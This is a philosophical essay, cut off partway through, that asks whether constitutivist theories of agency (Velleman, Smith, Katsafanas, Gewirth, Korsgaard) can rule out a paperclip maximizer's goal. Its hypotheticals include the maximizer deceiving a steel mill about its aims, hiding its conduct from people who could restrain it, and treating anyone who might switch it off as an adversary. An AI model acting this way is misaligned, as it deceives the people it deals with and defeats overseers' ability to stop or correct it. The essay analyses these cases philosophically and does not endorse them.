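This objection raises a difficulty about the maximizer, which has only one final goal. If agents also want self-understanding for its own sake, then the maximizer as defined doesn't want it, and Velleman would have to exclude its goal as impossible. But he would have to exclude the rescue planner's goal for the same reason. We could also make both of them agents by adding the drive towards self-understanding, without changing their original final goals. The maximizer would then insist on understanding what it did, and would still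 make paperclips. From here on, we can suppose that the maximizer has this drive.

Singh would replace goals with commitments. On his view, to believe something is partly to commit oneself to its truth, and to fear something is partly to commit oneself to its being dangerous. A person who makes such a commitment wills that her attitude be correct only if its object has that property. If wanting paperclips for their own sake similarly committed the maximizer to their being good, its goal would be defective if paperclips weren't good. But the formal idea of a commitment can't show that they aren't.

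### Whether single-mindedness makes more sense

By Velleman's measure, a paperclip maximizer is more intelligible than most people, because a single motive explains everything it does. Whether it buys a steel mill or is kind to a stranger, it does so because it expects more paperclips as a result. It can also predict its own behaviour well, because it only has to work out which option will produce the most paperclips. People often have competing motives that make their choices harder to explain. For example, a woman whose father is in hospital on the evening of her daughter's school concert has a strong motive to be at each, whichever she chooses.

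Velleman has a good reply to the objection that, if agents should do whatever makes more sense, perhaps the woman should try to love fewer people. As Hazlett explains, Velleman thinks that people should act authentically, and that someone is inauthentic if she acts on a false conception of what she is doing. The woman loves both her father and her daughter, so she misunderstands herself if she goes to the concert as though nothing else mattered to her. But she can make sense of going to the concert and worrying about her father throughout. Hazlett also notes that Velleman doesn't think ambivalence is always a vice.

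The aim of intelligibility may still put some pressure on agents to become simpler. In *Theory*, a chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) describes practical reasoning as trial and error in which people look for clearer and more coherent ways of living. Someone with many half-hearted projects might understand herself better if she dropped a few. But the search must also produce more "ingenuous" ways of living, so she can't simply pretend not to care about those projects. Intelligibility therefore doesn't require the woman to become single-minded or the maximizer to become less so, since paperclips really are all the maximizer cares about.

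On Velleman's account, what is valuable is what it makes sense to value, and this depends on a person's other responses. It makes sense for someone to laugh at a joke, for example, if it is like other things that make her laugh and unlike things that make her wince. A critic might object that the maximizer's explanations end too soon, because we can trace its reasoning back to the desire for paperclips but can't see why anyone would want them. A human being who cared only about paperclips would be hard to understand on Velleman's account, because the rest of her nature would give her so many other things to care about. But the maximizer has no other basic concerns that its devotion to paperclips could fail to fit.

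### The pressure towards morality

In *How We Get Along*, Velleman claims that practical reasoning is "pro-moral" and that there are rational grounds for morality but no rational guarantee of it. He doesn't claim to derive morality directly from self-understanding. Hazlett places his view between Kant's view that immorality is always irrational and Bernard Williams's view that reason leaves morality optional.

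The argument relies on a comparison with actors who improvise together. An actor who improvises alone only has to make sense of her own character. If she is on stage with others, what makes sense for her to do depends on what they do, and they depend on her in the same way. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Every agent aims to make sense to herself.
2. When she deals with other people, what it makes sense for her to do depends on what they do and how they understand her.
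3. So she can understand herself more easily if she and the others understand one another.
4. Honest cooperation is the simplest and most reliable way to achieve this.
5. So people settle into shared ways of acting that they all recognise.
6. Shared ways of acting work best if they are universal, transparent and mutual, which are also features of morality.

A queue at a bakery illustrates the last two steps. Everyone joins it on the same terms and can see what the others are doing, and it makes sense for each customer to wait because the others are waiting too. Someone who pushes to the front may get her bread sooner, but the others will ask her to explain herself, and she may not have an explanation that satisfies even her.

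This is at most a pressure, and it can preserve bad customs as well as good ones. Hazlett observes that, on Velleman's account, practical reason never requires people to change in ways that wouldn't make sense given how they now see themselves. His example is a committed racist who can't find any intelligible way to drink from the same fountain as the people she despises. If the whole town shares her attitude, everyone will understand her refusal.

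In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman says more about why shared ways of life nevertheless tend to be recognisably moral. He thinks human nature limits what people can converge on. For instance, they can't help disliking pain and separation, and they take an interest in human faces. They also have to coordinate without anyone managing the process, which favours arrangements that benefit everyone involved.

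So the moral content comes mostly from what human beings are like. A thousand paperclip maximizers living together would also settle into a shared way of life. Each would work for paperclips, know that the others were doing the same, and help them whenever this was useful. If the others decided to melt one of them down, it would understand why. Their customs would be as universal, transparent and mutual as any human custom.

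Velleman can largely accept this, because he is a relativist about morality. He thinks that every community must have a few norms, such as interpreting others charitably and making oneself easy to interpret, but he denies that any *moral* norm must hold in every community. He therefore concedes much of what the emptiness objection claims about content. The remaining dispute is whether the pressure would affect a single maximizer living among human beings.

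### Understanding without being understood

Velleman thinks that human beings need and want to deal with one another as persons. To do so, they have to interpret each other quickly, so they start by assuming that others have roughly the same beliefs and desires as they do. They also have to fit that assumption themselves. Velleman compares this to being the computer in a Turing test, which tries to convince someone that she is talking to a person. Others may stop dealing with anyone who is too strange.

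He allows for exceptions. A man can take bottle caps seriously as long as most of his serious concerns are ordinary, because he can pursue his hobby at home or with other enthusiasts. So could a person who collected paperclips. The maximizer has no ordinary concerns, so its neighbours would probably want nothing to do with it if they understood it properly, which would be a problem while it still depended on them for steel.

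But the maximizer could solve the problem by pretending. It could tell the steel mill that it was making office supplies to support a family, and learn to talk about the weather. It doesn't need to share human desires to predict what people will do, because it can study those desires and reason about them. The pretence also needn't be inauthentic in Velleman's sense, because the maximizer knows that it is deceiving the mill to get steel and so has no false conception of what it is doing.

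Velleman thinks that people can get away with being deceptive or inscrutable only rarely. Lying is also more complicated than telling the truth, because a liar has to keep track of two stories. This gives an agent who wants to understand herself some reason to be honest, but the strength of that reason depends on her abilities and on how much she needs other people. A forgetful person in a small village has a strong reason to be honest, while a maximizer with an excellent memory and its own steel mill has very little. So social pressure at most limits how the maximizer pursues its goal, and the limit loosens as the maximizer becomes more capable.

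Velleman's discussion of secrecy supports this conclusion. He says that someone with strong motives for lying or keeping secrets may have a reason to be uninterpretable to others, because otherwise he would become uninterpretable to "the minimal community consisting of himself". So understanding oneself can take priority over being understood by others when the two conflict. The maximizer's motive for misleading the steel mill is as strong as any it has, and if it confessed and lost its supply of steel, it would find its own behaviour baffling.

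Velleman could reply that an agent with no drive to live among other persons has no reasons, since he thinks reasons get their force from this drive. The maximizer's goal would then be ruled out as impossible unless the maximizer also wanted company. But this reply requires more of an agent than the original example did, because the woman who settles down to have a good cry can be alone and have no wish to see anyone. It would also mean that the rescue planner has no reason to save anyone if she doesn't care whether she ever speaks to the people she saves.

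## Smith's ideal agent and Katsafanas's will to power

Velleman could exclude the maximizer only by requiring every agent to want company. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Michael Smith (2025) argues instead that agents need one another because an agent's abilities are never quite secure while other agents might interfere with them. He starts from a thin account of agency and gets more content by asking what an ideal agent would be like. Paul Katsafanas builds the extra content into action itself, arguing that everyone who acts aims partly at overcoming some resistance.

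### From capacities to desires

Smith begins with a view he takes from Bernard Williams and rejects. On this view, people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if their beliefs and means-end reasoning were faultless, but nobody can criticise their intrinsic desires, Smith's term for what they want for its own sake. The maximizer has accurate beliefs and plans well, so on this view there is nothing wrong with it.

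Smith thinks this view undermines itself once we ask what an agent without faults would be like. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has two capacities, to know what the world is like and to realize its intrinsic desires in it.
2. An ideal agent has both capacities to the maximum, whatever the world is like and whatever it desires. It also has them robustly, meaning that it would still have and exercise them if things had been somewhat different.
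3. Agents exist over time, so an ideal agent must have and exercise these capacities at every moment it exists.
4. Its later capacities depend on its earlier self. If its earlier self preserved them only because it happened to want to, they aren't robust.
5. So an ideal agent must intrinsically desire to have these capacities in the future, and not to interfere with its own later exercise of them.
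6. Its capacities also depend on other agents, who might deceive it, obstruct it or fail to help it. If they treat it well only because they happen to want to, its capacities aren't robust.
7. So ideal agents live among other ideal agents. All of them intrinsically desire that every agent have these capacities, and that they themselves not interfere with anyone's exercise of them.

To illustrate step 4, suppose a young man who cares only about excitement turns down a drug that would have left him unable to concentrate at forty. If he turned it down because it sounded dull, his older self can concentrate only by luck. Smith adds that ideal agents need self-control, in case they become apathetic or weak-willed. He also allows them to interfere with someone who is interfering with others.

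On Smith's theory, what anyone has reason to do depends on what her ideal counterpart would want her to do. So if the argument works, everyone has reason to help others to have the two capacities and not to interfere with them, whatever she herself wants. Smith calls these reasons moral because they are unconditional. They cover our treatment of infants and many animals as well as adults, since anything with the two capacities is an agent.

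In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith hoped that ideal reasoners who made their moral beliefs cohere would all end up with the same intrinsic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he thinks the book failed to establish this, and he no longer relies on coherence. Two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, might each reach a coherent view and find good grounds for rejecting the other's premises. Smith couldn't say whose premises were better without assuming what he was trying to prove. Anyone who accepts the relabelling argument would expect this. The remaining question is whether robustness can establish that ideal reasoners would share the same intrinsic desires.

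### How robust the maximizer is

The maximizer protects its capacities only because this leads to more paperclips. So it lacks both desires that Smith requires, and his argument would exclude its goal as defective.

Yet the maximizer is less likely than most people to harm its later self. A woman who wants excitement at twenty and quiet at sixty may ruin her health in the meantime, but the maximizer always wants the same thing, so it has the same reason every year to look after its memory. Smith objects to relying on this kind of harmony, because an agent's earlier self may damage its later self in nearby possibilities where their desires conflict. If a fault had made the maximizer want stamps last year, it might have sold its furnaces to buy a printing press.

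The force of this objection depends on which possibilities are nearby. The maximizer guards its goal, since losing it would mean fewer paperclips, so the possibility in which it wanted stamps may be remote. Smith's ideal agent could also lose one of its required desires. Smith says that it would then use self-control to make itself do what it has most reason to do. He imagines someone who pinches himself whenever he doesn't want what he thinks best, until the pain brings his desires into line. But the maximizer could use the same safeguard if it found itself neglecting its furnaces. In both cases, the safeguard works only while the agent still believes that it should pursue its goal, whether that is making paperclips or protecting agents' capacities.

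Instrumental reasons do not always lead the maximizer to protect its memory. Suppose a mill owner offers it a huge supply of steel for letting him damage its memory, and the steel would yield more paperclips than a good memory would. The maximizer accepts, and from then on it is a worse agent by Smith's measure. An ideal agent would count the damage as bad in itself, though other considerations might outweigh it.

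It is less clear that the maximizer goes wrong when it lets someone melt it down for wire. Smith requires an agent to have its capacities at every moment it exists, and a melted maximizer no longer exists. Lindeman accepts a similar point in defending Smith in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*. She says agents' capacities can cause their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse.

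### Missiles and friendships

Lindeman is responding to Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016). One of his objections, as she reports it, concerns what he calls the robustness thesis, that an ideal agent is equipped to stay ideal as far as this is up to her. Many things can be good of their kind without lasting. A good missile, for example, destroys itself when it reaches its target. Bukoski thinks that unless Smith can explain why agents differ from missiles, Smith has simply picked the description of agency that makes it easier to derive morality.

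Lindeman replies that even a missile has to be robust for a while, because its heat-seeking system must keep working until it has guided the missile to the target. In general, a capacity should last until it has made its contribution. She then uses Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that can be completed and activities that can't. Telling a joke is complete at the punch line, but spending time with friends has no point of completion, even though people stop eventually. Lindeman thinks that realizing one's intrinsic desires is like spending time with friends. Eating a peach ends the desire for a peach, but what people want for its own sake is to care for their families, stay healthy or be good neighbours, and they never finish doing these things. So an agent's capacities should last indefinitely.

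Lindeman's examples are all human desires. The maximizer's goal might be one that an agent can complete. Suppose it has turned everything within reach into paperclips that will never rust, and the only metal left is its own body. Its goal will be complete once someone melts it down to make the last paperclips. At this point the maximizer is more like a missile, which is destroyed in achieving its purpose, than like a friend.

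Smith could answer that a maximal capacity to realize desires doesn't depend on which desires the agent has, so an ideal agent must be equipped for desires that never run out, even if its own desires will. This may accurately describe a very versatile agent. A factory that can make anything is in one sense better than one that can make only buttons, but an owner who wants only buttons has no reason to maintain the other machinery. Similarly, it isn't obvious why the maximizer should maintain capacities that its own desires don't require.

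### The step to other agents

Bukoski also objects to what he calls the symmetry thesis, that an agent's relationship to other people doesn't differ in any relevant way from her relationship to her future self. An obvious difference is that she will *be* her future self, or at least be psychologically continuous with her. If Smith can't explain why this is irrelevant, he seems to have assumed the impartiality he wanted to derive.

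The step is also hard to justify because Smith has to show that an agent must have goodwill towards others, while what protects the agent is their goodwill towards it. Imagine a community in which everyone is ideal except the maximizer. The others want every agent, including the maximizer, to have the two capacities, and they don't interfere with it, so it is just as secure as they are. Its lack of goodwill reduces their security, not its own, since it might turn their cars or their doctors into paperclips. They may restrain it if it tries, which gives it a reason to behave well or to hide what it is doing, but it can act on that reason for the sake of paperclips.

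Lindeman thinks he can do this without the symmetry thesis, by relying on two more specific similarities. An agent can directly exercise only her present capacities, but she can affect both her own future capacities and other people's. She also depends on help from both her past self and others. So she can harm her own future by harming someone she will later need. For example, a woman who wrecks a medical student's career may find thirty years later that there is nobody to operate on her. She can't know in advance whom she will need, and in principle it could be anyone. Lindeman concludes that only an agent who wants everybody's capacities to flourish, and not merely for her own sake, can be sure of not undermining herself in this way.

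This is a good argument for being cautious, but caution doesn't require an intrinsic desire. A homeowner who can't know whether her house will burn down can buy insurance without valuing it for its own sake. Similarly, the maximizer can spare the medical student as long as the chance of needing a surgeon (or an engineer) justifies what the maximizer gives up by doing so.

Lindeman answers that good odds aren't enough, because an ideal agent must have anything it might possibly have needed to remain ideal, however unlikely that need was. But goodwill can't guarantee this either. Lindeman says in a note that someone who helps another agent may enable that agent to hinder her later, and that Smith has to explain why this wouldn't count as undermining herself. For example, if the maximizer teaches metallurgy to an agent who loves stamps, that agent may later melt the maximizer down to build a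 printing press. So if robustness covers every remote possibility, neither goodwill nor calculation achieves it. If it covers only the likelier ones, which of the two is safer depends on which other agents are around.

### A maximizer without rivals

Smith considers agents who don't need the goodwill of others, because they can dominate everyone or because nobody can reach them. He says such an agent is still fragile, since there are nearby possibilities in which it is less powerful or less isolated. This is convincing about most human tyrants, who could usually lose everything in a single mutiny.

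The argument is less convincing for a maximizer that is the only agent for a thousand light years around and can repair itself. For it to have a hostile neighbour, history would have to have been very different, so this isn't a close possibility in any obvious sense. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith says that agents couldn't robustly have maximal capacities in a world without other agents. If so, the last agent in the universe would fall short of the ideal however capable it was, and would come closer if benevolent neighbours arrived, even if it never needed them. A finite agent is probably safer among friends, other things being equal, but the lone maximizer would gain so little from friends that it is hard to see their absence as a defect in what it wants.

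Even this maximizer arguably once depended on whoever built it. That is a reason to think its builders needed some concern for its capacities, and the maximizer may have been lucky that they had it. But its past dependence doesn't show that it needs any concern for its builders' capacities.

### Paperclips as one goal among several

Even if Smith's argument succeeds and an ideal agent must have the two desires, it can have others too. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith was troubled by arbitrary intrinsic desires, meaning those that another ideal agent might lack. He now accepts them, because he thinks it is up to each of us to decide how to live. He therefore recognises a reason to do whatever one wants, in addition to the reasons to help and not to interfere.

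So an ideal agent could want as many paperclips as possible to exist, for no further reason, as long as it also had Smith's two desires. His argument excludes paperclips only as an agent's *sole* final goal. It also excludes the rescue planner as she stands, because she doesn't object to interfering with people in itself and would kill one person to save two. Relabelling can change whether an agent meets this standard, because the standard refers to agents' capacities. But the standard gives no reason to prefer the planner's goal to the maximizer's, since either agent could meet it by adding the same two desires to her original goal.

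How much this addition would change the maximizer's conduct depends on how an ideal agent weighs its desires. Smith says any of the three kinds of reason can outweigh the others. The reason not to interfere with someone is stronger the more the interference would damage her agency, so it counts heavily against killing her and hardly at all against causing her a very faint pain. When the reasons conflict, the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is closest to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal.

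Smith wants his account to leave room for ordinary life. People may spend time with friends or make art when they could be helping strangers, and he thinks it would sometimes be a mistake not to. By the same reasoning, a maximizer with the two extra desires may spend some of its time bending wire when it could be teaching children to read, and sometimes that might be what it had most reason to do.

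Smith's account may allow the maximizer to kill someone for a trillion paperclips. He says that the two required desires must be "suitably strong", which almost certainly rules out the killing if it means strong enough to keep agents safe from one another. But he sets no limit on how strong an agent's other desires can be, and the maximizer's desire for paperclips is very strong. He admits that the weights are vague, and suggests making them more definite through social rules and further reflection on values such as equality, respect and dignity. He would allow this reflection to draw only on moral convictions that fit the three reasons he has already derived. That excludes mere prejudice, but it may not settle much, because people who accept the same three reasons can have different ideas of dignity, which may imply different weights.

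### Why an ideal advisor

Smith treats an agent's ideal counterpart as an advisor. The maximizer lacks the two required desires, but its ideal counterpart has them, and on Smith's theory the maximizer has reason to do what that counterpart would want it to do. Bukoski's normativity objection is that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In the argument about robustness, an ideal agent is an excellent member of the kind *agent*. In Smith's earlier theory of reasons, it is a fully rational agent, whose desires settle what is worth wanting. Even if every excellent agent has a certain desire, it doesn't follow that every fully rational agent does.

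Lindeman tries to connect the two senses. She points out that, on Smith's earlier theory, a fully rational advisor must be fully informed, because a misinformed advisor who wanted the right things would just be lucky. An advisor with no intrinsic desire to protect its own reasoning would also want the right things only by luck, since damaging its judgement might be the best way to satisfy its desires, and it might then form false beliefs about what is desirable. So a fully rational advisor must also have whatever desires an excellent agent needs. This is plausible for the desire to protect one's own judgement, but the desire to protect everyone else's still depends on the argument about people one might need later, such as the medical student. Lindeman isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds. She thinks that depends on whether he can defend his theory of reasons and his claim that the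 function of agents is to realize their desires.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, raises a different difficulty about the advisor. He calls Smith a partial constitutivist, because in Smith's theory it is *good* to be the kind of agent that explains our reasons, but actual agents needn't be like that. This helps with Enoch's shmagents, since even a shmagent's reasons could come from the desires of an ideal agent. But we might respond to something good by maximizing it, by being satisfied with enough of it, or by honouring it without promoting it. Leffler suggests that an advisor might be good enough without being ideal, just as a knife can cut bread without being perfectly sharp. He imagines an advisor who prefers lasagna to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagna, but prefers spaghetti Bolognese to all of them. This advisor is incoherent, but a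 person could still rely on it when deciding what to cook. So Leffler asks why anyone should listen to an ideal advisor rather than a "shmideal" one.

In the pasta example, the incoherence never affects what the advisor recommends. The choice of advisor matters much more to the maximizer, which could consult one with perfect knowledge and perfect means-end reasoning that lacked only the two required desires. This advisor is slightly less than ideal by Smith's measure, but it would recommend melting down the neighbours' cars, which the ideal advisor probably wouldn't. Smith can insist that reasons simply are what the best possible agent would want. Leffler allows that someone might fill the gap by explaining how we ought to treat the value of agency, though he expects this to be very hard. He thinks that without such an explanation, the theory leaves open which norms apply to us.

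### The will to power

Katsafanas gives agency more content in another way, by proposing two constitutive aims. The first, agential activity, is to act in a way that one approves of and would still approve of if one knew everything about the motives that produced the action. The maximizer achieves this easily, because it already knows what moves it and approves. Katsafanas says that this aim generates very little content on its own, so he adds a second, which he finds in Friedrich Nietzsche's account of human motivation. This aim, which Nietzsche called the will to power, is to encounter and overcome resistance in pursuing one's ends.

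The argument depends on what a drive is. A drive aims at a characteristic activity and finds various objects on which to direct it. If a woman has a drive to climb, this year's mountain is only an occasion for climbing, so reaching the top doesn't satisfy the drive, and she soon looks for another mountain. Katsafanas argues that in looking for new objects, we look for new resistances. If drives motivate all our actions, then whenever we act we aim both at some end and at overcoming obstacles on the way to it. He says, for instance, that he aims to write his chapter in a way that gives him difficulties to overcome. It follows that people have reason to do what lets them overcome resistance, and to reject values that conflict with this aim.

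It isn't obvious that a drive towards an activity is also a drive towards difficulty. A man who loves humming will always find new occasions to hum, but he doesn't seem to want humming to be hard. Katsafanas admits the claim is counterintuitive at first, but says empirical and philosophical considerations about human motivation support it.

If he is right, this standard does conflict with the way the maximizer chooses. Suppose it can use either a simple machine that will make a million paperclips or an unreliable one that will make one fewer but test the maximizer's ingenuity every day. It will use the simple machine. If it could turn all the metal on earth into paperclips by pressing a button, it would press the button. A climber might feel she had missed something if a helicopter took her to the summit, but the maximizer wouldn't feel that way about using the button.

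Katsafanas thinks that all actions have this aim, so on his view something with no interest in difficulty wouldn't be an agent, and he would have to exclude the maximizer's goal as impossible. We could try to avoid this by giving the maximizer the aim, as we gave it the drive towards self-understanding to satisfy Velleman. But that drive never had to reduce the number of paperclips it made, while an interest in difficulty sometimes would. The new agent might choose the temperamental machine. It could still want a great many paperclips for their own sake, since a project on that scale offers plenty of resistance, but it couldn't care *only* about how many there were.

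The rescue planner fails in the same way. If she can stop an epidemic with a cheap vaccine, she won't regret losing the chance to fight it heroically in field hospitals. So the standard doesn't favour saving lives over making paperclips. It may even make an agent with a bad goal worse, because a paperclip maker who enjoys overcoming resistance might prefer taking steel that people will defend to mining ore that nobody wants. Katsafanas claims that many important normative conclusions follow from his two aims, but these may not include a duty not to take other people's steel.

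### Human drives and other agents

Katsafanas discovers the will to power by studying human motivation. Even if drives move human beings whenever they act, other agents might work differently. The maximizer compares the likely results of its options, picks one, carries it out, and can explain why. This looks like acting, although the maximizer seeks no activity for its own sake.

Katsafanas has warned against putting too much into the definition of an activity. In his example, if we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, we can easily show that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But people can drive without trying to obey the law, so the result is of no interest. He argues that Korsgaard and Velleman both start with a modest account of action and later rely on a richer one. A critic can ask whether he does something similar when he moves from action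 in general to action that comes from drives.

Katsafanas could restrict his claim to human beings. They can't choose to have no drives, so an aim that came with human drives would give reasons to all of them, whatever else they wanted. That might be enough for many purposes in ethics. But the argument would then no longer apply to the maximizer, and the will to power wouldn't bind agents just because they are agents.

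### Good of its kind

This restriction would also make constitutivism look much like Aristotelianism. Aristotelians judge a living thing by the standards of its kind. An oak with shallow roots is a defective oak, and a cruel or cowardly person is, similarly, a defective human being. A critic can therefore argue that constitutivism becomes a form of Aristotelianism, because constitutivists get more content by describing a more specific kind of agent, and once the description is specific enough, the norms come from that kind and not from agency.

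Smith's theory already has something like the Aristotelian form. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind that comes with a standard for ranking its members from best to worst. His example is parasites, which we can rank by how well they feed on their hosts. He thinks agents are another such kind. Lindeman notes that among constitutivists, those classified as neo-Aristotelian most often explain agency this way.

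However, the theories differ in content. Smith's kind includes kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as well as people, so he isn't appealing to human nature. The collapse is a more serious threat to Katsafanas, if his argument depends on facts about human drives.

Whether the maximizer is defective depends on which kind it belongs to. It is an excellent maker of paperclips, just as a tapeworm can be an excellent parasite. If the only standards with much content are those of the human species, they don't apply to the maximizer, and an Aristotelian can say that it is dangerous to human beings but not that it is defective. Smith can say that it is a defective agent, but only if the standards for agents in general include goodwill towards other agents. To show that they do, he still has to justify the step from an agent's own security to everyone's.

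## From one's own agency to the agency of others

Smith has difficulty getting from an agent's own security to everyone's, which is one case of a wider problem. Suppose Korsgaard's regress argument works, so that every agent must value its own agency as an end. The maximizer would then have a second final goal, but it could still treat every other agent as raw material. To derive morality from agency, a constitutivist has to show that anyone who values her own agency must also value other people's.

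### What consistency requires

Consistency doesn't require an agent who values its own agency to value another's, even if the two are just alike, because something can matter to one agent and not to another. In chess, White has a reason to checkmate Black, and consistency requires her to accept that Black has the same kind of reason to checkmate her. This doesn't give her any reason to help him. Similarly, the maximizer can admit that a mill owner's agency matters to the mill owner just as its own agency matters to it, and still take the mill without inconsistency.

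Korsgaard agrees that consistency isn't enough. Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, explains how she distinguishes her view from two others. Followers of Thomas Hobbes try to show that people have self-interested reasons to take part in a moral system, but Korsgaard thinks conduct motivated by self-interest isn't moral. Some Kantians argue that I contradict myself if I value my own humanity and deny the value of yours. Korsgaard replies that consistency only forces me to grant that your humanity is normative for *you*, and she wants to show that it is normative for me.

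Consistency would require more of agents if they had to regard their own agency as good absolutely, not just good for them. Anyone who thought her agency was good absolutely, simply because it was agency, would have to say the same of everyone's. But a chess player can try hard to win without thinking that her winning would be good absolutely. A constitutivist needs a further argument to get from "good for me" to something that binds other people.

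### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth offered such an argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives its main steps, following a longer reconstruction by Deryck Beyleveld. Renumbered and slightly expanded, they are:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. This purpose is good, by my own standard of what is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose at all.
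4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
5. So I have a claim right to freedom and well-being.
6. Other agents who act for purposes have a claim right to theirs, for the same reason.
7. So every such agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

A claim right puts a duty on others, in this case a duty not to interfere. Freedom includes both control over what one is doing now and the long-term ability to exercise such control, which a prisoner or a slave mostly lacks. Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view, without asserting that her purpose really is good, and tries to show what she must accept to make sense of herself as an agent.

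This argument uses consistency more effectively than the simple one does. If I claim a right because I am an agent, I have to grant you the same right, and your right puts a duty on *me*. So an agent who accepts step 5 can't easily avoid the remaining steps.

The maximizer can accept the first four steps. It acts for a purpose, regards that purpose as good, and needs to be in working order to achieve it. It needs this only until its last useful act, just as someone who intends to end her life needs to be alive until she does it. The disputed move is from step 4 to step 5, from needing something to having a right to it.

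Some needs don't give rise to rights. A burglar may need an unlocked window, but he doesn't think the householder has a duty to leave one open. Gewirth would say that freedom and well-being are different because an agent needs them whatever her purpose is. But a chess player needs her king whatever her plan is, since the game ends when she loses it, and she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to attack it. She can accept that he is entitled to attack it while doing everything she can to stop him. The maximizer can take the same attitude towards anyone who might switch it off.

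Gewirth answered this by holding that if I ought to do something, then, by the same criterion, I ought to be free to do it and others ought not to prevent me. But in chess, for example, if castling is White's best move, then she ought to castle by the criterion of what helps White win. By that criterion, it would also be best if Black didn't prevent her. Black isn't trying to help White win, though, so this criterion gives him no duty.

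### A proof by computer

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. They were testing the argument's logic, not defending its premises. The program accepted the whole proof, but only after they had added or amended several premises. Their route from step 4 to step 5 goes roughly like this:

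- My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me.
- If something is possible, and is necessarily good for some agent, then it ought to be the case.
- So it ought to be the case that I have freedom and well-being.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Something is impossible just when somebody successfully interferes with it.
- So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my freedom and well-being, which is what it means for me to have a claim right to them.

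The second line is one of the added premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that it expresses the intuitive idea of seeking the good and gives rise to an "instrumental obligation". Such an obligation would normally belong to the agent who has the end, but the "ought" in this premise belongs to no one in particular. So the premise takes us from what is good *for me* to what ought to be the case, which later lines turn into a duty for everyone else. Anyone who doubts that needing something gives a person a right to it will doubt this premise for the same reason.

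The proof does support Gewirth's claim that getting from "I" to "every agent" is a matter of logic. It relies on the philosopher David Kaplan's idea that some sentences, such as "I am here now", are true whoever says them. If every agent who says "I have a right to freedom and well-being" must be speaking the truth, then every agent has the right. The program also found a model that satisfies all the axioms, so they are consistent. But this model contains only one individual, so it has no second agent whose needs could conflict with the first's.

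### Kornai's bound on artificial agents

Kornai proposed using Gewirth's argument to limit what artificial agents would do. He drew an analogy with mathematics, where we know that no artificial agent, however capable, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and we know this without knowing its goals. Kornai thought that if Gewirth's principle were equally certain, it would bind any agent able to follow the argument, so we wouldn't need to give the agent human values first. He said that the argument, if free of error, would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for such agents.

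Kornai made this depend on someone first showing formally that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. He knew that many philosophers rejected the argument. Kai Nielsen, for example, thought it had to be wrong and that the task was to find out where. The 2019 proof doesn't meet Kornai's condition, because it relies on an axiom about goodness that a critic can reject, and he wanted a derivation that relied on no further axioms. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present their work only as a first step towards assessing his claim.

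Even a conclusive argument wouldn't make it impossible for an agent to violate a right that it is committed to respecting, in the way that geometry makes it impossible to square the circle. Kornai acknowledges that the pain of contradicting oneself is relatively mild, and that people live with contradictions all the time. He suggests, more speculatively, that agents who accept the argument might have an evolutionary advantage and restrain those who don't. He also worries that artificial agents might not recognise human beings as agents, much as people who believe that a goldfish has a three-second memory may not think they owe it anything.

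Even if the maximizer always followed Gewirth's principle, it could keep its final goal. It would have to leave people their freedom and well-being, but it could make paperclips from ore that nobody needed. So the principle would limit how the maximizer pursued its goal without ruling out the goal itself. That would be enough for Kornai, who wanted to prevent a catastrophe, not to give machines a complete system of ethics.

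### Are reasons public?

Korsgaard tries to move from valuing one's own agency to valuing the agency of others without first establishing a right. In *The Sources of Normativity* she argues that reasons are public by their nature, so that your reasons have force for me as well as for you. If this is true, I don't need an argument to get from my private reasons to yours, because I have no private reasons. Korsgaard thinks that if I have to share your reasons, I also have to value their source, your humanity.

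She supports this with an analogy to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and nobody else could ever know what "S" stands for. If he wonders whether he has used it correctly today, he can only consult his own impression. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so there is no difference between correct and incorrect use, and the sign doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings in this respect. To call something a reason for an act is to say that one should do the act because of it, and this requires two parties, "a legislator to lay it down, and a citizen to obey".

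Ben-Moshe reports a common objection that distinguishes two kinds of egoist. A "logical egoist" thinks that he has a reason whenever he believes he has one, and that nobody could correct him. The analogy between reasons and meanings may refute him. A "rational egoist" thinks she has a reason to do something only if it advances her interests. She can be wrong about whether it does, and other people can correct her. Her reasons are therefore public in the way that meanings are, but she doesn't share other people's reasons.

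The maximizer is in the same position as the rational egoist, except that it cares about paperclips instead of its own interests. If an engineer shows it that its furnace wastes steel, it will accept the correction. If she wants to go home early because her son is ill, it can point out that her train doesn't run on Sundays. It understands her reason well enough to notice a mistake in her reasoning, but it has no wish for the boy to recover. The analogy with language supports only the claim that others must be able to understand someone's reason, not that they must share it.

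Ben-Moshe tries to defend a qualified version of Korsgaard's conclusion using Adam Smith's ideas. On this account, valuing one's own perspective involves valuing other people's, because people can imagine being someone else in that person's situation and can judge both perspectives as an impartial spectator would. But Ben-Moshe makes the account conditional on certain psychological capacities, above all the capacity and desire for mutual sympathy. The maximizer can imagine the engineer's situation accurately, but it doesn't want to give her sympathy or receive hers.

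### Interacting with oneself

Korsgaard later took a different route, in *Self-Constitution*. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs her argument as follows:

1. Anyone who interacts with a person has to respect that person's humanity.
2. Nobody can avoid interacting with herself.
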